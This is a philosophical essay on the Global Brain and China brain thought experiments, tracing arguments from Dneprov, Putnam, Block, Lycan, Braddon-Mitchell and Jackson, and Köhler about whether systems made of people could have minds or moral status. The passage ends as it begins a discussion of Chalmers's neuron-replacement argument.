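# The Global Brain thought experiment and the moral status of systems made of many people

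## The case and the question it raises

The Global Brain is a thought experiment in which the whole adult population of the Earth runs one robot. Each adult does the job of a single neuron, communicating by telephone. Together they do the processing that a human brain normally does, and the robot behaves very much like a human being. Philosophers use the case to ask whether a system made of many people could have a mind of its own, in addition to the minds of the people in it, and whether it could matter morally for its own sake.

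The name and present form of the Global Brain case come from Sebastian Köhler's *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* (2023). Köhler, a philosopher at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, wanted to know whether we could decide how to treat robots morally without first settling whether they have minds. He adapted the case from the "China brain", which goes back to Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He worked from the updated version in Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's *Four Challenges to Functionalism* (2007), in which each citizen of China stands in for a neuron. Köhler replaced them with the population of the Earth, and changed the name to match, to avoid any stereotyping or exoticizing in the older version.

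Since the 1980s, writers on technology have also used "global brain" for the idea that the internet is joining its users into a planetary intelligence. That forecast about a real network is separate from Köhler's case, in which people deliberately copy the workings of a human brain.

### How the system works

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson build up the case in stages, which makes the role of the telephones clearer. They begin with an android, a robot in human form, whose brain is a computer running a program that mimics a human brain neuron by neuron. On this picture, a neuron is a small input-output device. The signals it receives from other neurons determine which signals it sends on. A program that captures this for every neuron, along with the connections between neurons, will turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the brain does. The next stage moves the computer out of the android's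 body and links the two by radio, which changes only where the processing happens. In the last stage, people replace the computer.

Every adult receives a list of instructions and a phone that shows the caller's number. The instructions specify which numbers to dial when calls come in from certain numbers or combinations of numbers. Each list models one neuron. The holder has no discretion, and anyone who follows the list does what that neuron would have done.

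Suppose someone holds out a cup of tea to the robot. Its cameras and microphones register this, and phones ring among the people who stand in for the neurons nearest the senses. They look at their lists and dial. The people they reach do the same, and after an enormous number of calls, phones ring among the people who stand in for the neurons that control the muscles. Their phones send signals to the robot's limbs and voice, and the robot takes the cup and says thank you.

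Köhler requires the robot's behavior to match a human being's in counterfactual circumstances as well as actual ones. If things had gone differently, the robot would still have behaved much as a human would. For example, it would have pulled its hand back if the tea had been scalding. A fixed script of calls that could produce only the robot's actual behavior that afternoon would not meet this condition.

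The system is the robot plus the population of the Earth. Neither is enough alone, and the robot by itself is a shell with sensors and motors. Some versions of the China brain leave the robot out, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that this changes the case. In their view, people who pass signals around in the right pattern are only crunching numbers if the signals have no natural link to anything in their surroundings. Such an arrangement would have no mental life, or at least none like ours. The robot provides that link, because the calls start when it senses something, such as a cup of tea, and end with it reaching out its hand.

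Each person in the system already has a mind and matters morally, and would even if they all stopped communicating by phone. The question is whether the system itself also has a mind and matters morally.

None of these people needs to know what the system is doing. Someone whose phone rings may not know that there is a robot, or that it has just accepted a cup of tea. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe another case, in which a man called Tex, in a laboratory in Dallas, works through a rule book for Chinese characters he cannot read. His results steer a robot on the other side of the world. The robot, the book, a radio and parts of Tex's brain together make up a Chinese speaker called Lin. As the robot enters Kowloon, Lin might believe that she is entering Kowloon, while Tex may never have heard of the place. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think Lin really does understand and believe things.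 That is open to dispute, but even if they are wrong, a worker can carry out every step correctly without knowing what the steps add up to.

In practice, nobody could build such a system. Köhler admits that the Earth has too few people, since a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say the same of China, and add that the calls could never go fast enough, that the citizens would get bored and careless, and that nobody has such a program or ever will. They do not think this disqualifies the case. A theory of what minds are has consequences even for things that nobody will ever build, and since we can understand the description, it is fair to ask whether the thing described would have mental states like ours.

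### What two theories of mind imply about it

A mental state is a state of mind, such as a belief, desire, pain or experience. Most of what follows uses a toothache as the example.

Behaviourism is the view that having a mental state is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Psychologists have also used the word for doctrines about how to do their science, but here it means the philosophical doctrine that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* lists as "analytical", a claim about what mental words mean. In the same encyclopedia's *Functionalism* (2004), Janet Levin gives the deliberately crude example that to have a toothache is to be disposed, other things being equal, to cry out or moan and to rub one's jaw. The definition mentions nothing inside the person, and critics think this is its mistake. A person with a good enough motive can suppress every sign of severe pain,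 and a skilled actor can produce the signs without the pain. What people do also depends on their other beliefs and desires, so no mental state has its own pattern of behaviour.

Functionalism takes those other beliefs and wants into account. It holds that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever it is made of. To adapt Levin's account of pain, a toothache is the state that tooth damage tends to cause, that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong and the desire to be rid of it, and that leads to wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire gets in the way. In human beings, some sort of neural activity plays this role. If something else played it in an android, the android would have a toothache too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* compares mental states to mousetraps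 and keys, which are what they are because of what they do, not what they are made of.

If the robot's jaw is damaged, the robot moans and rubs it, and it continues or stops in whatever circumstances a human would. According to behaviourism, the system is therefore in pain. Functionalism also requires the right causes and effects inside the system, and the Global Brain has these too. A person stands in for every neuron and a phone call replaces every signal between neurons, so every causal relation among the states of a human brain has a counterpart in the telephone network. If functionalism is true, the Global Brain has the same mental states as a human being.

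Many people find this very hard to believe, because the system consists of a great many people dialling numbers, none of whom feels any pain in the jaw. Block presented his original case as an objection to functionalism on these grounds, and Köhler treats the Global Brain as the same type of counterexample before turning to the moral questions it raises.

### Believing and feeling

Two people who share this disbelief may doubt different things. One may doubt that the system has beliefs and desires, while the other doubts only that it feels anything, or is phenomenally conscious. A thing is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that thing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel prefers to define the term by example. His *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016) counts sensory experiences, vivid emotions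 and dreams among the clear positive cases, and the release of growth hormone and standing intentions among the clear negative ones. The throb of a toothache is therefore phenomenally conscious, but an intention to see the dentist on Thursday, which a person can keep all week while thinking about other things, is not, even though it is also a state of mind.

Philosophers differ over which mental states they deny to the China brain. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson report that some of those who use the example grant the system beliefs and desires but find it absurd that it feels anything. The robot responds to its surroundings and alters them in ways that we associate with purposive, informed behaviour, and that seems a fair basis for saying that it has beliefs and desires. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson leave feeling to another chapter, and in this one they defend functionalism only for states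 like belief and desire and for traits like intelligence. Block doubted whether his system had any mental states at all, especially felt ones. Köhler works with the broader version of the intuition, on which the Global Brain has no mental states of any kind.

The system with the damaged jaw may believe that its jaw is damaged, want it mended and book a repair, yet feel no pain. Someone who accepts this description grants that the Global Brain has a mind, so they cannot argue that it does not matter morally because it is mindless. They would have to argue that it does not matter because it does not feel, which is a narrower claim and needs its own defence.

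### The choice between a human and the Global Brain

A thing has moral status when it or its interests matter morally for its own sake. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, contrasts a person with a painting. We may have a duty not to damage either, but the usual reasons to spare the painting concern its owner and the people who enjoy looking at it, whereas we have reason to spare the person for their own sake. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum make the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. If we have good reason to treat a thing as if it had moral status only because other beings would otherwise suffer, that reason does not give the thing moral status.

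So the Global Brain would not have a stronger claim to moral status if some of its members enjoyed the work or the neighbours had grown fond of the robot. If the telephone duty were ruining several billion lives, that would be a strong reason to end it, but it would not weaken the system's own claim to moral status.

Köhler imagines that we must either kill a human being or shut down the Global Brain. He finds it very clear that we should shut it down. The people in the network would not have to die, since they could put down their phones and go home, so the choice is between one human life and whatever claim the system has as a system.

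Köhler concludes from this that we should not grant the Global Brain the same moral status as a human being. He also draws a stronger conclusion, that it quite plausibly has no moral status at all, because there is no question about whom to save. The ease of the choice does not establish the stronger conclusion by itself. Plenty of people would save a human being before a rabbit without hesitation, and many of them believe that rabbits matter morally. Jaworska and Tannenbaum go further and warn against inferring a difference in status from a difference in the strength of our reasons, since a human being may have more to lose by dying than a rabbit has. Köhler's stronger conclusion therefore depends on his explanation of the reaction, which is that the Global Brain seems not to matter because it seems not to have a mind.

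Köhler supports the diagnosis with an observation about how the reaction develops. Anyone who met the Global Brain would in practice meet the robot. It would chat, flinch and accept tea, and the visitor might at first be inclined to grant it moral status. Then the visitor would find out about the telephones, conclude that the system plausibly has no mental states, and withdraw that status. Köhler bases this prediction on reflection about a case that nobody has encountered, but the reaction is easy to recognise. The robot behaves the same after the discovery, and the visitor has changed their mind only about whether the system has mental states.

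An assumption that Köhler calls Orthodoxy would explain the second step. According to Orthodoxy, a thing has moral status only if it is capable of having mental states or belongs to a kind that is capable of having them. This allows moral status for a person in dreamless sleep, who is still capable of having mental states, and for a human being who has permanently lost consciousness, whose kind is capable of having them. If the Global Brain has no mental states and never could have, it meets neither condition, and a visitor who holds Orthodoxy and comes to believe this has to stop attributing moral status to it.

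Orthodoxy states only a necessary condition, so finding that the Global Brain has beliefs would not settle whether it has moral status. Orthodoxy also doesn't specify which mental states count. Köhler notes that the prominent views disagree about whether consciousness, preferences or higher cognitive capacities matter. If consciousness is what counts, the Global Brain's moral status depends on whether it feels anything, but if preferences count, its desires might be enough even if it feels nothing. Orthodoxy is still a substantial claim. Jaworska and Tannenbaum point out that people also raise the question of moral status for trees, species, ecosystems and mountains. Anyone who accepts Orthodoxy and thinks that mountains have no mental states must deny that mountains have moral status, even if there are other reasons to leave them alone.

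## People standing in for neurons, 1961 to 1978

### A computer made of mathematicians

A short story came close to Block's case seventeen years before he published it. Its author, the Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, wrote science fiction as Anatoly Dneprov. In *The Game*, Dneprov (1961) describes a congress of 1,400 young mathematicians who have been arguing about whether machines can think. One Sunday a professor called Zarubin arranges them all in rectangles in Lenin Stadium and teaches them rules for passing on binary numbers. The narrator has to repeat only the first four digits of each number he hears to the next team. Other players add their own number to the one they receive, and the result determines which neighbour they turn to. They do this for four hours in the heat without knowing why, and one bored student walks out before the end.

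The next day Zarubin asks whether anybody speaks Portuguese, and nobody does. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells the participants that they translated it into Russian at the stadium. They had been running a program for the Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgian delegation served as its memory, the Ukrainians had the grammatical rules, and the Russians had the dictionary. In English, their translation reads "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator guesses at once that the student who left had spoiled it.

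Zarubin argues that the players translated the sentence without knowing what they were doing, so translating it took no thought, and a computer that does the same work does not think either. Only one delegate, Golovin, objects. He says that each player acted as a single switch or neuron, and that nobody claims a single neuron thinks, because it takes many neurons together to produce a thought. Zarubin replies that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the players could know about. Golovin sits down, and Zarubin declares that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking itself, which he calls a higher form of motion of living matter.

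Zarubin mocks Golovin's objection without answering it. The players' ignorance shows that none of them understood the sentence. It would show that nothing understood it only if a whole could never understand what its parts do not, and Golovin had just denied that. A Portuguese speaker's neurons don't understand Portuguese either. But the stadium is a poor candidate for a mind on almost any theory, because it translated only one sentence and had no senses, no body and nothing like a desire. A functionalist could agree with Zarubin about the stadium and still think that a system with the full organization of a human being would have a mind.

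The story seems not to have influenced the philosophers who later built similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* treats their work as apparently independent of it. A Russian philosopher, A. L. Dobrokhotov, eventually recalled the plot in an interview but not its author. The English translation appeared only after someone else recognised the story.

### Putnam's rule about swarms

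Philosophers came to systems of this kind through the theory of pain. In 1967 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in *The Nature of Mental States* that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He rejected the view that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. He pointed out that an octopus can feel pain, and that it would be remarkable if octopus and mammal brains were always in the same chemical state when the animals felt pain.

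Putnam described an organism with a table. For each state the organism can be in and each set of signals from its senses, the table gives the probabilities of its next state and its movements. In his view, an organism can feel pain if it has the right kind of table. Putnam did not fully specify that kind, but he thought the organism would need something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body.

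Putnam then added the restriction that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that each have a table of the right kind. He said this was meant to rule out swarms of bees as single feelers of pain. If every bee can feel pain, the rule implies that the swarm cannot feel pain as a swarm, however closely the bees work together. Putnam gave no further argument for the rule, which excludes a result he evidently found unacceptable. At first sight it also excludes the Global Brain, since each of the people in it can feel pain.

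### Davis's robot full of offices

In 1974 Lawrence Davis presented a case of this type at a colloquium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett summarized it in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978). Davis starts from a functionalist theory of pain, whatever its details, that describes the jobs parts of the nervous system do when a person is in pain. He then gives those jobs to telephone lines and offices full of staff, perhaps inside a giant robot. When the staff have done everything the theory requires for pain, a functionalist has to say that the robot is in pain and that its pain is as real as ours, even though the staff may feel only mild interest in their work.

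Unlike Dneprov's stadium, this system has a body, and the question is whether it feels pain. Davis does not commit to a particular theory of pain, which makes his case hard for a functionalist to answer. If a better theory adds another function, Davis can add an office to perform it. A functionalist could still adopt a restriction like Putnam's and say that nothing staffed by people can feel pain, but Block later argued that this restriction does not work.

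### Block's machine table

Block built his own case around two ways a theory of mind can go wrong. A theory is "liberal" if it attributes minds to things that lack them, and "chauvinist" if it denies minds to things that have them. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberalism, and people who identify pain with a brain state of chauvinism, since on that view a creature without a brain like ours could never be in pain. Block wanted to show that functionalism has the same problems.

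He began with a simple version, called machine functionalism, according to which each mental state is a state in a machine table. His example is the table for a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Coin | Machine is in state S1 | Machine is in state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing and goes to S2 | Gives a Coke and goes to S1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke and stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel and goes to S1 |

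The machine starts in S1. A nickel moves it into S2, where one more nickel buys a Coke, so S2 keeps track of the five cents already paid. S1 and S2 could physically be positions of a lever or charges in a circuit, as long as they relate to the coins, the drinks and each other as the table specifies. As a crude picture of machine functionalism, Block suggests thinking of S1 as a desire for a dime and S2 as a desire for a nickel, though no functionalist believes that a Coke machine desires anything. According to the theory, a human being also has a table, a vastly larger one, and having a toothache is being in one of its states.

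### From little men to a nation

Block next imagines a body that looks like yours from the outside but has a group of little men living in its hollow head. Inside the head, the nerves from the sense organs connect to a bank of lights, and a set of buttons connects to the nerves that control movement. A card on a bulletin board shows which state the system is in, and each man is responsible for one entry in the table that describes you. One man, for instance, acts only when the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, when he presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". He rarely has to act, and his job takes very little intelligence, but together the men make the body follow the same table as you.

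Such men could hardly exist, so Block offers a version he thinks is more likely to be physically possible. He guesses that a billion people might be enough, and he picks China because it has about that many. He imagines that we convert the Chinese government to functionalism and that it agrees to realize a human mind for an hour. Each citizen gets a two-way radio and does the job of one of the little men. Satellites visible to the whole country display the current state in place of the card, and radio connects the system to the artificial body.

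In this original version, each citizen carries out one entry of the table, which concerns the state of the whole system, rather than standing for a neuron. Since each combination of state and input has a single entry, only one citizen acts at each step while the others watch the sky. The later version in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* assigns one neuron to each citizen, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar arrangement, with lists of phone numbers, to Block himself. The neuron version copies the inner workings of a brain, whereas Block's original only has to match a person's table.

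Block argues that the nation could share your functional organization for just an hour. That organization includes how you would react to a week with nothing to read but the *Reader's Digest*, but the nation does not have to go through such a week to share it. He reasons that a machine table is a list of conditionals, each specifying what a system would do if it were in a given state and received a given input. All of them can be true of a system that exists for only an instant. Köhler's counterfactual requirement rests on a similar idea.

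Block also has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. A flood on the Yangtze could disrupt the simulation by frightening the citizens, while an ordinary brain can't be disrupted in this way. He answers that whoever describes a system decides what counts as its inputs, and he counts only signals in the nerves of the artificial body. What the citizens see and hear for themselves can disrupt the system without being an input to it, just as a saboteur's piece of tape can jam a computer without being an input to the computer.

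Block does not think that just anything can count as an input, though. Suppose functionalism required only that a system's inputs, outputs and internal states relate to one another as ours do. If a rich sheikh took control of Bolivia's economy and arranged its finances to match his own mind, with credits and debits as inputs and outputs, the economy would then count as having mental states. Block rejects this version of functionalism because he treats it as a fixed point, without arguing for it, that the Bolivian economy could not have mental states. The nation of China avoids this objection because its artificial body has the same sort of inputs and outputs as a person.

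### The Absent Qualia Argument

Philosophers use "qualia" to mean the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a toothache. Block calls his argument the Absent Qualia Argument because it concerns a system that may have the right functional states but no qualia. The argument runs as follows, with the throb as the example.

1. If machine functionalism is true, every mental state is identical to a state in the machine table. The throb is then identical to some particular state in the table, which we can call T.
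2. The nation of China has the whole table, so it can be in T.
3. If there is nothing it is like to be the nation of China, it does not feel the throb even when it is in T.
4. There is prima facie doubt that there is anything it is like to be the nation of China. (Prima facie doubt is doubt at first sight, which further argument might remove.)
5. So there is prima facie doubt that the throb is identical to T, and therefore that machine functionalism is true.

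The argument can move from the nation of China to human beings because the theory says that the throb and T are the same thing. If so, nothing can have one without the other, and a single system that is in T and feels nothing would refute the theory. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth step. Block does not claim to know that the nation feels nothing, so the argument casts doubt on functionalism but does not prove it false.

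### Why Block rejects Putnam's rule

A functionalist might accept all this and use Putnam's restriction to exclude the nation of China. Block considers this ad hoc and tries several versions of the rule. A rule that excludes only things whose parts all have the organization of a being that can feel would not exclude the nation, because its artificial body is a part that feels nothing. A rule that excludes anything with a sentient part would be too broad, because a pregnant woman or a person with a parasite may have a sentient part and still feel pain. On the best version he can find, a thing cannot feel pain if sentient parts play a crucial role in giving it its functional organization.

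To test this version, Block imagines a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are much smaller than our elementary particles. They spend a few hundred years imitating our kind of matter by building spaceships the size of electrons and protons and flying them exactly as those particles move. In bulk, the ships behave like oxygen, carbon and other elements. You arrive, unaware of this, and start a colony, where you breathe the air and eat the plants you grow. Because your body constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings, after a few years it consists mainly of tiny people in spaceships.

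Block sees no reason why you should be less able to think or feel pain. The electrochemistry of your synapses, the junctions between your neurons, is unchanged, and as far as anyone knows, a change that leaves it alone does not affect the mind. Yet your body now depends on parts that are themselves sentient for its organization. If Block is right about you, this version of the rule is false. Someone could insist that the colonist slowly stops feeling anything, and our evidence cannot strictly rule this out because it all comes from ordinary matter. But they would need to explain why the crews make a difference when every signal in the brain stays the same.

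The example weakens many people's first objection to the Global Brain, that it cannot have a mind of its own because it contains so many others. The colonist's body contains far more minds. According to Block, the relevant difference is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. The spaceship crews maintain the physics of a brain, and no method of psychology or neurophysiology could detect them, whereas the citizens in the nation of China replace the brain's processing. Philosophers have since proposed other rules against one conscious thing having others as parts, and those rules must also account for this example.

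### Fleas in the head

Block also considers an objection. If an X-ray showed thousands of trained fleas inside your head, each carrying out one entry of your table, you would surely not conclude that you had never felt anything. According to the objection, you therefore have no reason to doubt that the nation of China feels.

Block's answer depends on whether you can know from the inside that you have qualia, whatever is in your head. He is undecided about this, but he thinks his argument survives either way. If you cannot, then finding fleas in your head should make you doubt your own qualia, just as he doubts the nation's. If you can, then a head full of fleas would have qualia in your case, but this assumes what he doubts, that such a head could have qualia. He compares the objection to asking a man who doubts that there is a God what he would say if he turned out to be God. Since you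 do have qualia, someone who doubts that flea-heads have them should also doubt that you are a flea-head.

The reply shows that Block's doubt is consistent, but it gives no reason for having the doubt, and he goes on to look for one.

### How much the intuition is worth

Block warns against relying on intuition here, since people once found it obvious that the Earth does not move. He thinks intuitions about minds are especially suspect because no physical mechanism, whether a crowd of little men or a brain, looks like a plausible source of feelings such as toothache, and the brain looks least plausible of all.

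He nonetheless sees a difference between them. We know that we have brains and qualia, so we know that a thing with a brain can have qualia, even though nobody can explain how. We don't know this about systems run by little men, and we can't learn it from their behaviour, because somebody designed them to mimic us. When the artificial body screams and winces, the best explanation is that its makers copied our behaviour, and that explanation doesn't involve pain. The same is true of the robot in the Global Brain. This removes one reason to think the system is in pain, but it isn't evidence that the system feels nothing, since a good enough copy might reproduce the pain as well.

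Block argues that the intuition has a rational basis because the system differs so much from us. It may have our machine table, but it need not process information as we do, and its physiology is nothing like ours. He says it is not unreasonable to think that our mental states depend on how we process information, on our physiology, or on both. If the only reason to credit a system with a mind is that somebody built it to have our machine table, these differences are a reason to doubt that it has one.

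Block also says we should not accept a theory with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, cannot explain the absurdity away or show that it is misleading or irrelevant, and have no good reason to believe the theory. He argues that the usual case for functionalism, which appeals to common knowledge about what causes pain and what pain causes, is a bad one. He admits that his argument would be vulnerable to a good explanation of why the consequence only seems absurd. Defenders of functionalism can therefore reply by finding better arguments for the theory or by explaining the intuition away, for instance by appealing to the size or speed of the system.

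### Beliefs without feelings

Block reaches a different verdict on what he calls Psychofunctionalism, a version of functionalism that takes its account of mental states from scientific psychology instead of common sense. Every true psychological theory about human beings would also be true of a system that matched us by this standard, even if little men carried out its most basic operations. Block accepts that there is good reason to credit such a system with some mental states. If psychologists found that remembering something means storing a sentence-like record of it, and one of the little men had stored such a record, we might well say that the system remembered what was recorded.

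He does not extend this to qualia. He argues that psychology experiments would give the same results on a system that matched us but felt nothing, so we cannot learn from them what feeling is. He tentatively suggests that qualia depend on the physiology of our information processing, not just on the flow of information. He also mentions patients who, after a frontal lobotomy, say they still have pains but are no longer bothered by them. This may show that pain has two components, a felt quality and a functional role. The system of little men might have the role without the feeling.

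If you have a headache and believe that you have one, a system with all your beliefs will also believe that it has a headache. If the system has no qualia, its belief will be false. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain. Block disagrees, but he adds that if they were right, the system would not have the belief at all, and Psychofunctionalism would fail for beliefs as well as for feelings.

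The Global Brain is closer to this system than to Block's original nation, because its members copy a human brain neuron by neuron. Any true psychological theory about us would presumably hold for it too. By Block's reasoning, there is good reason to think that the Global Brain has beliefs and other states that psychology can explain, and the remaining doubt is whether it feels anything. His paper therefore gives less support than one might expect to the intuition Köhler uses, that the system has no mental states at all.

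Block used his nation of China case to test a theory of the mind, and moral status was not yet the issue. The imagined system runs for an hour and then stops. If it had a mind like a person's, one might ask whether stopping it would be wrong.

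## Replies from size, speed and gradual replacement, 1980 to 2007

Block had admitted that his argument would be weakened if somebody could explain why a mind made of people seems absurd without being so. Several later replies offer such an explanation, attributing the impression to the size of the system or to the position from which we picture it. The philosopher David Chalmers instead started from an ordinary conscious brain and asked what could happen to its experience if its parts were replaced one at a time.

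### How many people the table needs

Block guessed that a billion people might be enough to carry out a person's machine table. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who drew heavily on neuroscience, put the number at 10^30,000,000 or more, according to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987). The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

The possible inputs alone can reach a number of this size. Block's Coke machine has two inputs and two states, so its table has four entries. If a machine instead took its input from a row of on/off switches, each extra switch would double the number of possible patterns. Ten switches would allow 1,024 patterns, and 100 million would allow 2^100,000,000. Multiplying the exponent by 0.30103, the base-10 logarithm of 2, converts this to about 10^30,103,000. A human eye has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells, so treating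 each cell as a switch produces the Churchlands' number from one eye. The full table would be larger still, since it has an entry for every combination of an input with a state.

The Churchlands argued that the number of people required undermines the intuition that Block's system feels nothing. People who have this intuition are picturing a billion citizens with radios. If a system with a human being's machine table would need more people than there are atoms, they are picturing the wrong system, and nobody can picture the right one well enough to trust an intuition about it.

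Sayan answers that the Churchlands were wrong to assign a person to every possible combination of input and state. He argues that people could simulate a mind in a way that needs far fewer of them, and that Block's intuition then regains its force. Arithmetic shows why the Churchlands' assumption is unsafe. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10^20 entries, and there would not be enough people to assign a clerk to each one. Yet a schoolchild with a pencil can work out any of those products when it is needed, using the few rules of long multiplication.

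Answering this way weakens one of Block's reasons for doubt, which was that a system with our table need not process information as we do. People who work out their answers have to store, combine and pass on information, so the system they form has much more going on inside it than a list of entries has. It may still be unlike a human mind, but someone would have to show that it is.

The Churchlands' number has no bearing on the version with one person per neuron. Common estimates give the human brain about 86 billion neurons, so that version needs about 86 billion people, roughly ten times the population of the Earth. If each neuron is either firing or silent, those people can form 2^86,000,000,000 different arrangements, or about 10^26,000,000,000, which is far larger than the Churchlands' number. But each person handles one neuron, whatever the arrangement, so the number of possible arrangements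 doesn't add to the number of people needed.

### How long a second would take

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson concede that the calls could never go fast enough, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has 7,000 outgoing connections, a common estimate, and fires once a second on average, a round assumption because real neurons vary a great deal. When a neuron fires, the person responsible for it has to call everyone at the other end of its connections, and each call takes five seconds. The world has about 8.2 billion people, including children, so each person is responsible for ten or eleven neurons.

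| | 8.2 billion people | 86 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per person | about 10.5 | 1 |
| Outgoing calls per person for one second of brain activity | about 73,000 | 7,000 |
| Time needed to make them | about 4.2 days | about 9.7 hours |
| Time needed for the hour Block imagined | about 42 years | about 4 years |

These times leave out sleep and the time spent answering calls. Someone has to answer every call, so a person with a single phone line would need about twice as long. Recruiting ten more Earths helps less than one might expect, because each person must still make 7,000 calls every time their neuron fires.

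At this rate, the robot would take four days to say a "thank you" that takes a person one second. If a human brain takes a fifth of a second to pull a hand away from a scalding cup, the telephone network would take about twenty hours, and the tea would be cold before the hand moved.

Block considered the objection that his system would be too slow to talk to or play bridge with, but he could not see why its time scale should matter. He imagined a race of intelligent beings who seem almost inanimate until we film them, speed up the film and see them conversing. They are saying that they can make sense of us only by watching films of us greatly slowed down. He thought it would be "crudely behavioristic" to deny them minds because they are slow.

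The reply is convincing about what happens inside the system. If every call is slower than the signal it replaces by the same factor, the calls still happen in the right order and have the right effects on one another. The network then has the same pattern of activity as the brain, only slower.

Slowness is a bigger problem for the robot's dealings with the outside world. Block's slow beings live among their own kind, at their own pace, whereas the robot lives among us. A conversation would be over before the network had processed the first syllable. Functionalists who define mental states partly by their links to things in the environment could fairly say that such a system does not have our functional organization, because it cannot respond to tea or scalding as we do. To restore those links, the organizers would have to give the robot a slow world. They could feed it a recorded scene stretched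 out over decades, but a computer-generated room running at the same slow pace would work better because it could react to what the robot did. Block's simpler reply is that a system of this kind working at normal speed is at least metaphysically possible, meaning that it could have existed even if our laws of nature forbid it, and his argument requires only that possibility. Köhler's story also requires the fast version, because the visitor chats with the robot before finding out about the telephones.

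Block's example of the slow beings also helps his opponents. The beings look lifeless to us but are not. If slowness can make a real mind look mindless, it may be part of the reason a country full of people dialling numbers looks mindless too.

### A brain seen from the inside

In 1981 William Lycan tried to explain away the intuition. He asked readers to imagine being shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing in the part of someone's brain that handles sensation, with molecules bouncing around them. It might seem absurd to them that this motion could be, or be crucial to, anybody's experience, even though the person has an ordinary toothache. Lycan thought that we make the same mistake about the little men in Block's hollow head, because we focus on what the little men are doing and never consider the whole person.

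In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, also published in 1981, Block reports this objection and says that David Rosenthal had made it to him too. He grants that it changes people's intuitions, but he replies with a version in which one little man runs the whole robot. The man's attention to a particular column of the machine table on his wall plays the causal role of the state the robot is in. This version has no crowd to distract us, so if the robot still seems to feel nothing, Lycan's explanation cannot be right for this case.

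The lone operator may also mislead us because he has a mind himself. He is plainly not in pain, and we may take his lack of pain for the robot's, much as the professor in Dneprov's story moved from the players' ignorance to the stadium's. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* compares the case to a Macintosh computer that runs Microsoft Windows inside one of its own windows by imitating the chip that Windows was written for. The Macintosh operating system directs every calculation, but only Windows has information about which menus it is displaying. In the same way, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson hold that Tex could memorize his entire rule book and do all the work in his head, and Lin would still be a distinct individual who shared his brain. She would depend on him so heavily that her thinking would suffer whenever he was bored or ill. On this view, asking the lone operator how he feels would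 not tell us whether the robot is in pain.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson explain the intuition that the China brain has no mind in much the same way as Lycan. They think we have this intuition because the system is so much bigger than we are that we cannot see it as one cohesive lump of matter. A highly intelligent being the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would find widely spaced objects sending simple signals back and forth to no apparent purpose. Philosophers among these beings might insist that there could be no intelligence in such a place, and they would be wrong. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that people who deny a mind to the China brain are making the same mistake.

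The comparison shows that a system can think even if it looks like pointless signalling to someone small enough to be inside it, as a brain would. This removes a bad reason to doubt that the China brain thinks, but gives no positive reason to believe that it does. We can correct the microbes because we already know that people with brains have minds, and Block had pointed out that we have no such knowledge about systems run by people. The positive reason has to come from functionalism or some other argument. The comparison also concerns only belief and intelligence, so someone who accepts it could still wonder whether the system feels anything.

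They favour an "arm's length" functionalism, which ties mental states to inputs from the environment and actions upon it. In the version without a robot, the citizens alone do not meet that requirement, so the theory is consistent with the intuition, which they share, that the citizens would have no mental life like ours. This version is therefore no longer a counterexample to the theory.

### What changes when each person is a neuron

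Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson have each citizen play the role of a neuron, rather than an entry in a table as in Block's version. This makes the case more threatening to functionalists in one respect. A functionalist could reply to Block that his nation matched us only superficially and that having a mind requires a closer match, for instance in how we store memories or draw conclusions. This reply fails against the neuron version. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson write that the system is like us in "just about every functional respect", and that if it still lacks mental states like ours, just about every variety of functionalism is false.

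In another respect, the change weakens the case. Block doubted that his nation had a mind because it had neither our psychology nor our neurophysiology, and the change removes part of that ground. The neuron version has our psychology if anything made of people could. It also has part of our neurophysiology, the pattern in which neurons excite and inhibit one another, though it lacks the chemistry. A person who still doubts that the system has mental states must say that the chemistry matters apart from its effect on which neurons fire.

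That view is possible, and Block was inclined to something like it for feelings. It is much less attractive for beliefs. If Anna's belief that the dentist is shut on Thursday guides what she says, plans and infers, it is hard to see why the belief should also require salts and proteins. The doubt about feeling holds up much better after the move to neurons than the doubt about thinking does, and Chalmers's argument is about feeling.

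### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argued that two systems with the same functional organization will have the same kind of conscious experience, even if one consists of neurons and the other of silicon chips. He called this the principle of organizational invariance. By organization he meant something fine-grained, such as the pattern of causal relations among all the neurons in a brain.

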